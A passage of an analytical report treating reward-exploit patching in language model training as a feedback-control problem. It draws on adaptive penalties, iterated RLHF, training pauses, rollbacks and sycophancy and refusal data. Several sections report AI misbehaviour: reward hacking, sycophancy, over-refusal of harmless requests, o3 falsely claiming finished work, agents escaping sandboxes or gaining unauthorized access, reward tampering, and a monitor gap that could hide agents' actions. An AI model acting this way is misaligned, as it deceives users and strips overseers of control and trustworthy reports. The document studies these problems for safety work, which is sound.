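Researchers have since applied the same update rule to language models, most often to control length. *Leash* (2025) raises the penalty on a reasoning model when its average answer is longer than a target length and lowers it when the average is shorter. The adjustments can be very small. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) includes such a rule for models that reason about video, with a learning rate of 0.01. If answers are 20% too long, the weight on the length reward rises by 0.002 per training step, so going from 1 to 2 would take 500 steps.

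That rule uses the average length instead of the length reward. The length reward is at its maximum for every answer below the target, so it would not show when answers had become too short. Developers who track an exploit with a measure that reaches its minimum at the intended level likewise cannot detect overcorrection.

Some evidence suggests that adjusting a penalty works better than guessing its strength. *LACONIC* (2026) compared an adaptive length penalty with three fixed weights, aiming for answers of about 1,000 tokens. The lightest fixed penalty barely shortened the answers, while the heaviest made them short but clearly less accurate. The adaptive penalty achieved better accuracy with substantially shorter answers. However, the paper tested only three fixed weights, and a better-chosen one might have come closer to the adaptive penalty's results.

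*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the length penalty while the model stays as accurate as it was before any shortening, and lowers it when accuracy drops. This guards against overcorrection, provided the developers measure the right kind of accuracy. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a heavy length penalty lowered accuracy on open-ended questions but not on multiple-choice ones. An adaptive rule based on the multiple-choice score would have kept raising the penalty.

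A few studies also show how the penalty changed during training. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trained a customer-service model that could hand out vouchers, and used a proportional-integral-derivative penalty to limit how often it did so. The model gave out many vouchers at first and quickly learned to cut back. With a limit of 20%, it later began exceeding the limit again, and the penalty spiked a second time around step 70. With a limit of 30%, training settled more smoothly. Two training curves are not enough to show that tighter limits cause more swings.

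In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the weight on a harmfulness limit rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model was back within it. The run lasted only 20 steps, too few to tell whether the weight would have kept cycling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes oscillation as a serious problem for the basic method.

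Some newer work tries to remove the swings. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that adding a proportional term is equivalent to an older optimization method. It borrows that method's rule of doubling the term's strength whenever the violation fails to shrink by at least 1% in a step. On a small test problem, this reduced the penalty's overshoot and kept the solution from going past its target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies an optimistic update to language models with several objectives. Its guarantee covers the final policy, which is more useful than a guarantee about the average over training.

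Controlling several behaviours at once may be harder. *LOCU* (2026) retested Stooke and colleagues' approach on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I = 0.001$, kept the costs relatively stable near their limits. This result suggests that the robustness Stooke and colleagues reported can weaken when several constraints act on one policy. It is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which cross-effects between two behaviours lowered the highest stable gain. A task with several constraints is also probably closer to the situation of developers who patch many exploits in one model.

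All these methods begin after someone has decided what to measure. The computer then reads the length, cost or voucher rate during training and adjusts the penalty automatically, so there is almost no discovery delay. The experiments therefore provide evidence about controlling a known exploit, but little about one that nobody noticed for ten rounds.

### Four rounds of reward-model retraining

Retraining the reward model on judgements of the latest policy's outputs can correct exploits that nobody has identified. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this for four rounds. To know the true reward, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

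In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model compared pairs of its answers. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these comparisons and then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They tested the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. Most settings used eight random seeds, and one used four.

In the first round, the policy eventually overoptimized, meaning its score from the reward model kept rising while its gold score fell. The average gold score was negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between the two scores had narrowed, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

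Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use the comparisons from earlier rounds:

| Training data for the new reward model | Share from the newest round, in round 4 | Size of the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 100% | One round's worth | Much better than a single round of RLHF |
| Equal sample from every round | 25% | One round's worth | Slightly better than the newest round only |
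| All rounds pooled | 25% | Four rounds' worth | Best |

They also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging either their scores or their weights. With the smaller reward models, this did little better than using the latest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. So did using the lowest score any of the reward models gave.

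Pooling may work by lowering the correction gain, though Wolf and colleagues do not propose this. In the fourth round, the newest comparisons make up only a quarter of the pool, so they presumably move the reward model less than they would on their own. The funnel example shows how this could help. Aiming by the average of all readings so far means correcting all of the first miss, half of the second, a third of the third and so on. With a reading error of 50 words, the typical error after four rounds falls to 25.

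The results do not support this as the main explanation. Taking an equal sample from every round also cuts the share of new comparisons to a quarter, but it helped only slightly. Pooling adds data from three more rounds, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the larger training set.

Pooling may not lower the gain on a new exploit. If earlier policies never tampered with tests, the old comparisons contain nothing about tampering and cannot dilute the new ones that penalize it. Pooling also keeps the evidence behind earlier corrections in the training set. In this respect it resembles letting patches accumulate, while training only on the newest comparisons is more like setting a new penalty each round.

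### Policies that did not recover

Results also depended on which policy each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of restarting from the original model, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round with the same method of sampling comparisons, so the data do not explain the failure. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

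Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after long optimization. The earlier formula for the correction gain would predict this. The less the answers vary where training starts, the lower the gain, so even a well-aimed patch may have almost no effect.

The experiment does not show whether delay causes oscillation, because each new reward model learned from the policy immediately before it. This corresponds to $d = 0$ in the patching equation, which predicts no oscillation at that delay unless the gain exceeds 1. The average gold score also cannot show whether a particular behaviour overshot its intended level. For example, answers could have become too short in one round and too long in the next while the overall score improved.

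Retraining is also not guaranteed to settle. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem about models that change the data on which developers later retrain them. The theorem guarantees steady convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. They note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. With their KL penalty weight of 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 relative to another's would multiply its relative odds by about 22,000 in a fully optimized policy.

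None of these experiments varies both the strength and the delay of patches to a reward model. Researchers could adapt Wolf and colleagues' set-up to do so by collecting comparisons from a policy several rounds old and varying the weight of the new comparisons in training. They could track answer length along with the gold score. The original four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single A100 graphics processor, plus about 18 hours to score the results. With $d = 2$ and a gain near the stability limit, one full cycle would take ten rounds, so a run of two cycles would take about 175 hours per seed, excluding scoring.

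## Pausing, rolling back and resetting

The patching equation assumes that training continues while developers diagnose an exploit and build a patch. Chemical plant operators often have to work this way, because the reactions continue while they think. Developers, by contrast, can stop a training run, and the saved weights will be the same a month later. They can also copy the weights or return to an older copy. If developers can stop training without losing much, delay might hardly matter.

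### Steering instead of aiming

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a version of this argument in February 2025, in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build or retrain their own successors. Much of the argument applies to any repeated training.

Millidge compares alignment to sending a rocket to Mars. Missions succeed because sensors and thrusters correct the rocket's course in flight. If engineers could choose only the launch angle, they would miss by millions of kilometres, because turbulence and uneven thrust push the rocket off course. They might even prove that no achievable precision would be enough. Millidge thinks much of alignment theory has assumed a launch without steering, in which developers must give an AI exactly the right values before self-improvement begins.

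With feedback, the starting point only has to be close enough for corrections to work, and Millidge suggests that models such as Claude may already be close enough. Developers do not need an accurate theory of how training changes behaviour, provided that they keep the system near its target, where simple approximations hold. However, they need a control that always moves the behaviour further in the intended direction when they increase it.

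Millidge accepts that a long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. A controller can partly compensate by reacting to how fast the error is growing, as the third term did in the Safety Gym experiments. But Millidge expects delay to be easier to remove from self-improvement than from a physical process, because developers can pause after each round for as long as they need to test and correct the model. Even if they could not pause, rounds lasting weeks or months would leave time for people to take part.

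### A target nobody has defined

One commenter on Millidge's essay replied that alignment, unlike a thermostat, has no clearly defined set-point (the value a controller steers toward) and no reliable measure of the distance from it. If developers had both, the commenter argued, they would not need control theory, because they could follow a gradient and change the weights until the distance was zero. Without a perfect measure, any correction is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimize for it.

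The claim about gradients is too strong. Following a gradient is a form of feedback control, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments it was subject to the same delay limit as any other correction. Even with a perfect measure, a delay in receiving it would still limit the gain.

The point about measurement is much harder to answer. Feedback removes the difference between a measurement and a target, so if either is wrong, good control smoothly produces the wrong behaviour. Millidge lists both the target and the sensors among the unsolved problems, and expects that fully observing a model will require large advances in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents.

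Developers who don't know how far they are from the target can still correct course if they know the direction. Suppose they can tell only whether answers are too long or too short, and they adjust the average length by 10 words at a time. With no delay, answers that start 95 words too long end up within 10 words of the right length. But even this method fails under bias substitution. With Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, developers who watched only length would have thought each step was an improvement.

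The objection is therefore stronger for some behaviours than for others. For test tampering, the intended level is zero and developers can check whether the test files changed. For sycophancy, reasonable people disagree about where politeness ends. For a model's values as a whole, there is no agreed target or trusted measure. Another commenter added that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so developers cannot plot the path they should follow.

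### Which delay a pause removes

Delay in the patching equation is measured in training rounds, not days, so exploitation doesn't change while training is stopped, however long the repair takes. Developers who stop training when they discover an exploit therefore remove the repair delay, but not the discovery delay, because the rounds before discovery have already happened.

Suppose discovery takes one round and repair takes three. If training continues during the repair, $d = 4$, so by the limits derived earlier the largest gain without oscillation is 0.082 and steady exploitation is at least $12.2r$. If the developers stop training at discovery and resume when the patch is ready, $d = 1$, the largest gain rises to 0.25, and the minimum steady exploitation falls to $4r$. At a pressure of 20 words per round, pausing lowers that minimum from 244 surplus words to 80.

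These figures assume that the policy responds as soon as training resumes. If one of the three repair rounds is needed to retrain the policy, the pause cannot remove that round, and the floor is $6.75r$. A pause also lowers the floor much less when discovery takes longer than repair. With three rounds of discovery and one of repair, the floor falls only from $12.2r$ to about $9.5r$.

If a training round takes a week and the developers stop for three weeks after each one, training takes four times as long. A team that knew exactly what its pending patches would do could reach $5r$ without stopping, so frequent pauses make most sense when the effect of a patch is hard to predict.

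During a pause, developers can also test the patch by applying it to a copy of the policy, training the copy for a while and measuring the result. If a patch meant to remove 80 words removes 120, they can cut its strength by about a third before resuming the main run, assuming its effect is roughly proportional to its strength. The trial takes computing time, and a short one may miss side effects that develop slowly.

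Millidge proposes stopping after every round, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. This could remove discovery delay as well and lower the floor to $r$, but only if the tests catch each exploit in the round it appears. More time allows bigger tests. If an exploit occurs in one in 10,000 transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing an example, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance.

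A larger sample does not help if the test cannot detect the exploit. After its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Pausing for longer to run the same tests would probably have revealed nothing. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

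### Going back to an earlier policy

A pause leaves the exploit in the policy. To remove it without waiting for corrections to work, developers can roll back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training. They can also restart the policy from the reference model and train it on the patched reward.

| Action | What it erases | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
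| Pause | Nothing | The exploit and the flaw in the reward | Time |
| Rollback | Everything the policy learned after the checkpoint | The flaw in the reward, and any exploitation learned before the checkpoint | Repeating the lost rounds |
| Restart under a patched reward | Everything the policy learned in this stage of training | Flaws the patch missed, and bad habits in the reference model | Repeating the whole stage |

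Suppose an exploit lengthens answers by 20 words per round and developers discover it after five rounds, when answers are 100 words too long. Rolling back five rounds removes all 100 words, along with anything useful the policy learned in those rounds. Rolling back only three leaves answers 40 words too long. Developers therefore need to know when the exploit began, but it may have been too rare to notice then. If test tampering doubles every round and developers find it at a rate of 6.4%, a checkpoint from five rounds earlier already has a rate of 0.2%. Unless they also fix the environment, tampering will return to 6.4% five rounds after the rollback.

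A rollback also changes the size of the patch the developers need. A patch designed to remove the 100 surplus words would leave the restored policy 100 words too short, because the rollback has already removed the surplus. After the rollback, they need only offset the 20 words that the flawed reward would add in each new round.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again. Anthropic therefore found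 the behaviour within about three days of training after it began, which kept the rollback short.

Another experiment by Anthropic gives a reason to prefer a rollback to a patch. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated computing environment meant to contain it), attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model misbehaved less before this training. If a model learns such general habits from exploits, patching the environments afterwards may not remove those habits, but rolling back to a checkpoint from before the exploits would. Anthropic did not compare the two remedies.

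A full restart simplifies the control problem. Each complete run becomes one round, and developers can avoid extra delay by testing the finished policy before they patch the reward again. If the original reward adds 100 surplus words and each patch removes half the remaining surplus, successive runs end 50, 25 and about 13 words too long, but developers must repeat the whole training stage three times. The example also assumes that the new policy does not find a different exploit, which a restart cannot guarantee. Restarting does restore variety in the policy's answers, and Wolf and colleagues blamed the loss of that variety for the policies that did not recover.

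Developers can also withdraw a model after release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but by then users have already encountered the exploit.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers of the most advanced models stopped training several times in 2026, mostly after AI agents had accessed systems without permission. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), the latter named after the model it was preparing to release. OpenAI stopped training again in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

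| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What changed before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to production training environments | About a month | A rebuilt system for managing environments, and a new review for every repaired one |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, network controls and wider monitoring |
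| OpenAI, summer | A larger reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | Stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | A classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs to security flaws that its own AI agents had found, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
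| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Work on security and alignment still under way in early December |

These pauses are weak evidence about reward patches because most of them served to contain the models. OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, but it published no measurements of exploitation before and after these improvements, so readers cannot estimate a correction gain.

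The summer pauses gave both companies time to shorten future discovery delays. OpenAI had previously monitored only some of its training runs that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Both limits start only when the system flags something, so an exploit that it misses can still last for many rounds. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

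Anthropic built a similar monitor for its higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand or a better classifier was ready. OpenAI also restarted in stages, training and testing at a smaller scale before it resumed the large run. This is close to trying a patch on a copy, though a large run may respond differently from a small one.

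Anthropic's April freeze was closest to the repair the patching equation describes, but it mainly reduced the pressure. The company had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and reward exploits and configuration errors were outpacing repairs. If, for example, 15 flawed environments arrive each week and staff can repair 10, the backlog grows by five a week, however carefully they work. Once new environments stop arriving, the same staff can clear a backlog of 40 in four weeks.

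During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and readmitted them only after repair. But discovery delay lasts until someone believes the warning, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

During its September pause, OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1. It published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23.

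A day earlier, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A gap like this in a monitor can make discovery delay far longer than developers think.

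Unlike the summer and September pauses, Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considered stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), but wanted to slow it enough to proceed safely. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). UNN reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January.

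At the same time, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build its successors. This resembles Millidge's proposal to stop after every round, because the wait applies even if nobody has found a problem. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to competition and investor pressure. The wait slows self-improvement however Anthropic uses the time, but it shortens discovery delay only if Anthropic runs tests that can find what its earlier audits missed.

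## Which regime current practice resembles

Ordinary product releases provide more dates and more measurements of behaviour than the pauses and rollbacks of 2026, for which many dates but few measurements are available. OpenAI publishes test scores for each new ChatGPT model next to those of its predecessor, often in a system card (a public report on a model's safety tests), and users complain when they dislike a change. These records give some idea of whether developers correct too much, too little, or mostly by replacing one model with another.

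### What each regime would look like

The table gives surplus answer length, in words, at eight successive measurements under four invented patterns. The strong correction is the earlier example with a gain of 0.8 and $d = 1$. The weak one has a gain of 0.25, the same delay and a pressure of 20 words per round.

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, late correction | 100 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −76 | −28 | 33 | 55 |
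| Weak correction | 100 | 120 | 115 | 105 | 96 | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| Wrong target | 100 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Occasional replacement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A strong, late correction makes the error change sign more than once. A single reversal is weak evidence of this, because a patch aimed at the wrong length also causes one, after which the error stays constant. A weak correction leaves some of the error in place, here 80 words. When models are replaced only occasionally, behaviour barely changes for a long time, then changes a lot at once when a new or restored model takes over.

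Sparse measurements can hide all this. In the earlier example with a pressure of 1, a gain of 0.7 and $d = 2$, the correction is too strong, and the behaviour drops below its intended level twice between rounds 4 and 24. Someone who measured only in rounds 4, 14 and 24 would record 3.3, 4.0 and 4.8, which looks like a weak correction that is slowly becoming less effective.

A convincing diagnosis of the regime needs the same test on every model, a stated target, and a measure that detects both too little and too much of the behavior. It also needs enough measurements to detect an oscillation. Public data on language models rarely meet all these conditions.

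### A thumbs-up in the reward

Sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't, has the best-documented history. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

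OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for each unit of flattery and the thumbs data adds 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an extra unit of flattery lowers the total reward by 0.14 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.02 points, and training starts to encourage flattery.

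Most of OpenAI's checks before release gave good results. The model did well on fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the checks it required before release tested for it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, objecting that OpenAI relied on automated tests and user trials over the judgment of people who had used the model.

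The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished on the 25th. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty update for about four days.

Four days is short, but the patching equation measures delay in training rounds, and OpenAI has not said how many passed between when training began to reward flattery and when somebody noticed. Measured in releases, the discovery delay was one, because every check before release missed the problem.

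OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post on the episode, attributes the sycophancy to excessive attention to short-term feedback and commits the company to giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also decided to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. If the new tests work, they should shorten the discovery delay for sycophancy, but they may do little for traits nobody has thought to test for.

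### From flattering to cold to warm

The rollback removed whatever sycophancy the update had added to GPT-4o, but not what was already there. OpenAI's trained correction came with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 101 days after the rollback began. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

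If the intended score is zero, the fast model closed 64% of the gap in one release. This is only a loose estimate of the correction gain, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its sycophancy reward. OpenAI also trained on a sycophancy score, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning to flatter in ways the grader missed. The drop in sycophancy among real users makes this less worrying, but does not rule it out if the same kind of grader judged both sets of responses.

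Users then made the opposite complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that users had told OpenAI GPT-5 felt cold, and OpenAI executive Nick Turley conceded that the first version was "just very to the point" (Dataconomy, 2025). On 15 August, eight days after launch, OpenAI announced a warmer tone with small touches such as "Good question". More changes followed. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and announcements, and its last column is an interpretation of their wording.

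| Date | Change to ChatGPT's default tone | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes less formal and offers small compliments | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant becomes more conversational | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | A new system prompt makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | Warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured | Cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant drops phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." | Cooler |
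| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant ends fewer answers with teasers | Cooler |

This looks a lot like overshoot. OpenAI replaced a flattering model with a cold one, spent five months making it warmer, and then had to reduce the warmth again. By March, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 Instant's manner as sometimes "cringe".

Warmth and sycophancy are different, since a model can be friendly and still tell users they are wrong. OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy after the August change. If so, sycophancy stayed low while warmth went up, and the original coldness was a side effect of the correction or of something else in GPT-5, not a result of pushing sycophancy below its intended level. But Futurism pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. If the tests ignored small compliments, they would have found no increase even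 if the model gave more of them.

The complaints also had other causes. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) mentions shorter answers, slower responses and tighter limits on the number of prompts, and some users suspected cost-cutting. A person who has just lost access to a favourite model may describe all these problems as coldness.

A reversal in complaints also doesn't show that the model ever overshot what the average user wanted. Suppose people's preferred warmth is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and they complain when a model is more than 4 points from their preference. At a warmth of 7, 30% complain that the model is too warm and nobody complains that it is too cold. At 3, 30% complain that it is too cold and nobody that it is too warm. At the best compromise of 5, 10% complain in each direction. Like the person moving the funnel after every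 marble, a team that keeps responding to whoever is loudest will never stop adjusting.

OpenAI seems to have recognized this. In its first post on the GPT-4o episode, it argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. With GPT-5.1, it added "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" to the existing presets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Letting users choose their own target takes some pressure off the default, though it would not help with a user who chooses flattery.

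On balance, the record shows a correction with an unwelcome side effect, followed by a search for a tone that most people would tolerate. Oscillation from delayed feedback remains possible. To test for it, OpenAI would need to measure warmth and sycophancy separately, in the same way for every version, and ask the same group of users how much of each they want. It would also need to measure needless disagreement, which a sycophancy score would miss.

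### Refusing too much and too little

Refusal training can overshoot, so that a model trained to turn down dangerous requests also turns down harmless ones. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process, and found that Meta's Llama 2 refused many of them. This is good evidence of overcorrection in an early model, but it does not show that delay contributed. A model that judges requests by alarming words will refuse too much even if its developers have fully up-to-date data.

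Judging whether later models improved requires knowing both how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a cutoff. Suppose also that scores average 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Model | Cutoff | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
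|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| More cautious | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Less cautious | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Better at telling them apart (harmful average 3) | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Moving the cutoff lowers one error rate only by raising the other. A team that published only the rate that had just fallen could move the cutoff back and forth for years and report progress each time.

In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused safe questions or sounded preachy. When asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of what it couldn't do, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's weight and speed. OpenAI said the new model refused unnecessarily much less often, but gave no refusal rates.

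The accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the opposite error. Its scores give the share of responses that were not unsafe on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months later, gives new scores for the same models and adds GPT-5.5. Here are three categories from both cards:

| Category | Card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
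|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | March | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | |
| | May | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| Self-harm | March | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | |
| | May | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Sexual content | March | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | |
| | May | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |

For nonviolent illicit behaviour, the March scores improve steadily, while the May scores for the same three models go up, down and up again. A reader who combined the cards, or trusted only one, could easily see a trend that isn't there. OpenAI warns that values may differ between cards because it compares the latest version of each model and the tests vary.

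GPT-5.3 scores lower than GPT-5.2 on self-harm and sexual content in both cards. In the May figures, unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about sexual content rose from 6% for GPT-5.2 to 14% for GPT-5.3 and 19% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI relies on filters outside the model to catch such content. It saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tested GPT-5.3 with real users.

The timing fits a cutoff that OpenAI had set too cautiously in GPT-5.2 and then relaxed. But relaxing a single cutoff should have made the model less safe in every category, and GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on nonviolent illicit behaviour in the March test. OpenAI may have improved the model's judgement in some areas and relaxed the cutoff in others. We can't estimate the size of any original overcorrection without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

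OpenAI had already tried to avoid trading one kind of error for another when it trained GPT-5. It replaced refusal training with "safe completions", which reward the most helpful answer that stays within safety policy, so a borderline question can get a general answer instead of a refusal. This changes what the correction acts on, which adjusting the gain could not do.

The May card also gives average answer lengths on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. They were 2,208 characters for GPT-5.1, 2,145 for GPT-5.2, 1,724 for GPT-5.3 and 1,922 for GPT-5.5. Three weeks after releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI updated it to give fewer overly long responses. This is weak evidence of a swing from short answers to long ones and back, because the March card had GPT-5.3's answers slightly longer than GPT-5.2's, at 2,140 characters against 2,101. Between the two cards, OpenAI changed both the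 test's implementation and, on 16 March, GPT-5.3 itself.

HealthBench also rewards length, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. OpenAI now subtracts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. It estimated this adjustment by running several models at different levels of verbosity. The adjustment applies to the reported score, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses anything similar in training.

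### Claiming to have finished

For coding, the GPT-5 card gives a before-and-after comparison of deception, which is related to reward hacking but not the same. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning can teach this when an imperfect grader gives a false claim a high reward.

OpenAI's patch was to build tasks the model could not complete and reward it for admitting that it couldn't. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a search tool or removed an image the user was asking about.

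| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Deception with broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Deception about a missing image | 0.87 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench | 0.44 | 0.53 | 16% |

The last column assumes a target of 0 for deception and 1 for recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines to answer. The correction worked far better where the test closely resembled the training tasks. Most of the gap remained on AbstentionBench, which other researchers built and which contains a wider range of unanswerable questions. The gain a team measures on its own version of a problem may therefore be much higher than the gain on the problem users encounter.

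The rates would also miss a good deal of reward hacking. A model that rewrites the unit tests and openly reports it has exploited the reward without deceiving anyone. A model that gives up on tasks it could have finished would also look honest. GPT-5's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, offer some reassurance about giving up, since its accuracy without web access was 0.55 against o3's 0.54. But SimpleQA doesn't test whether a model persists with a difficult program.

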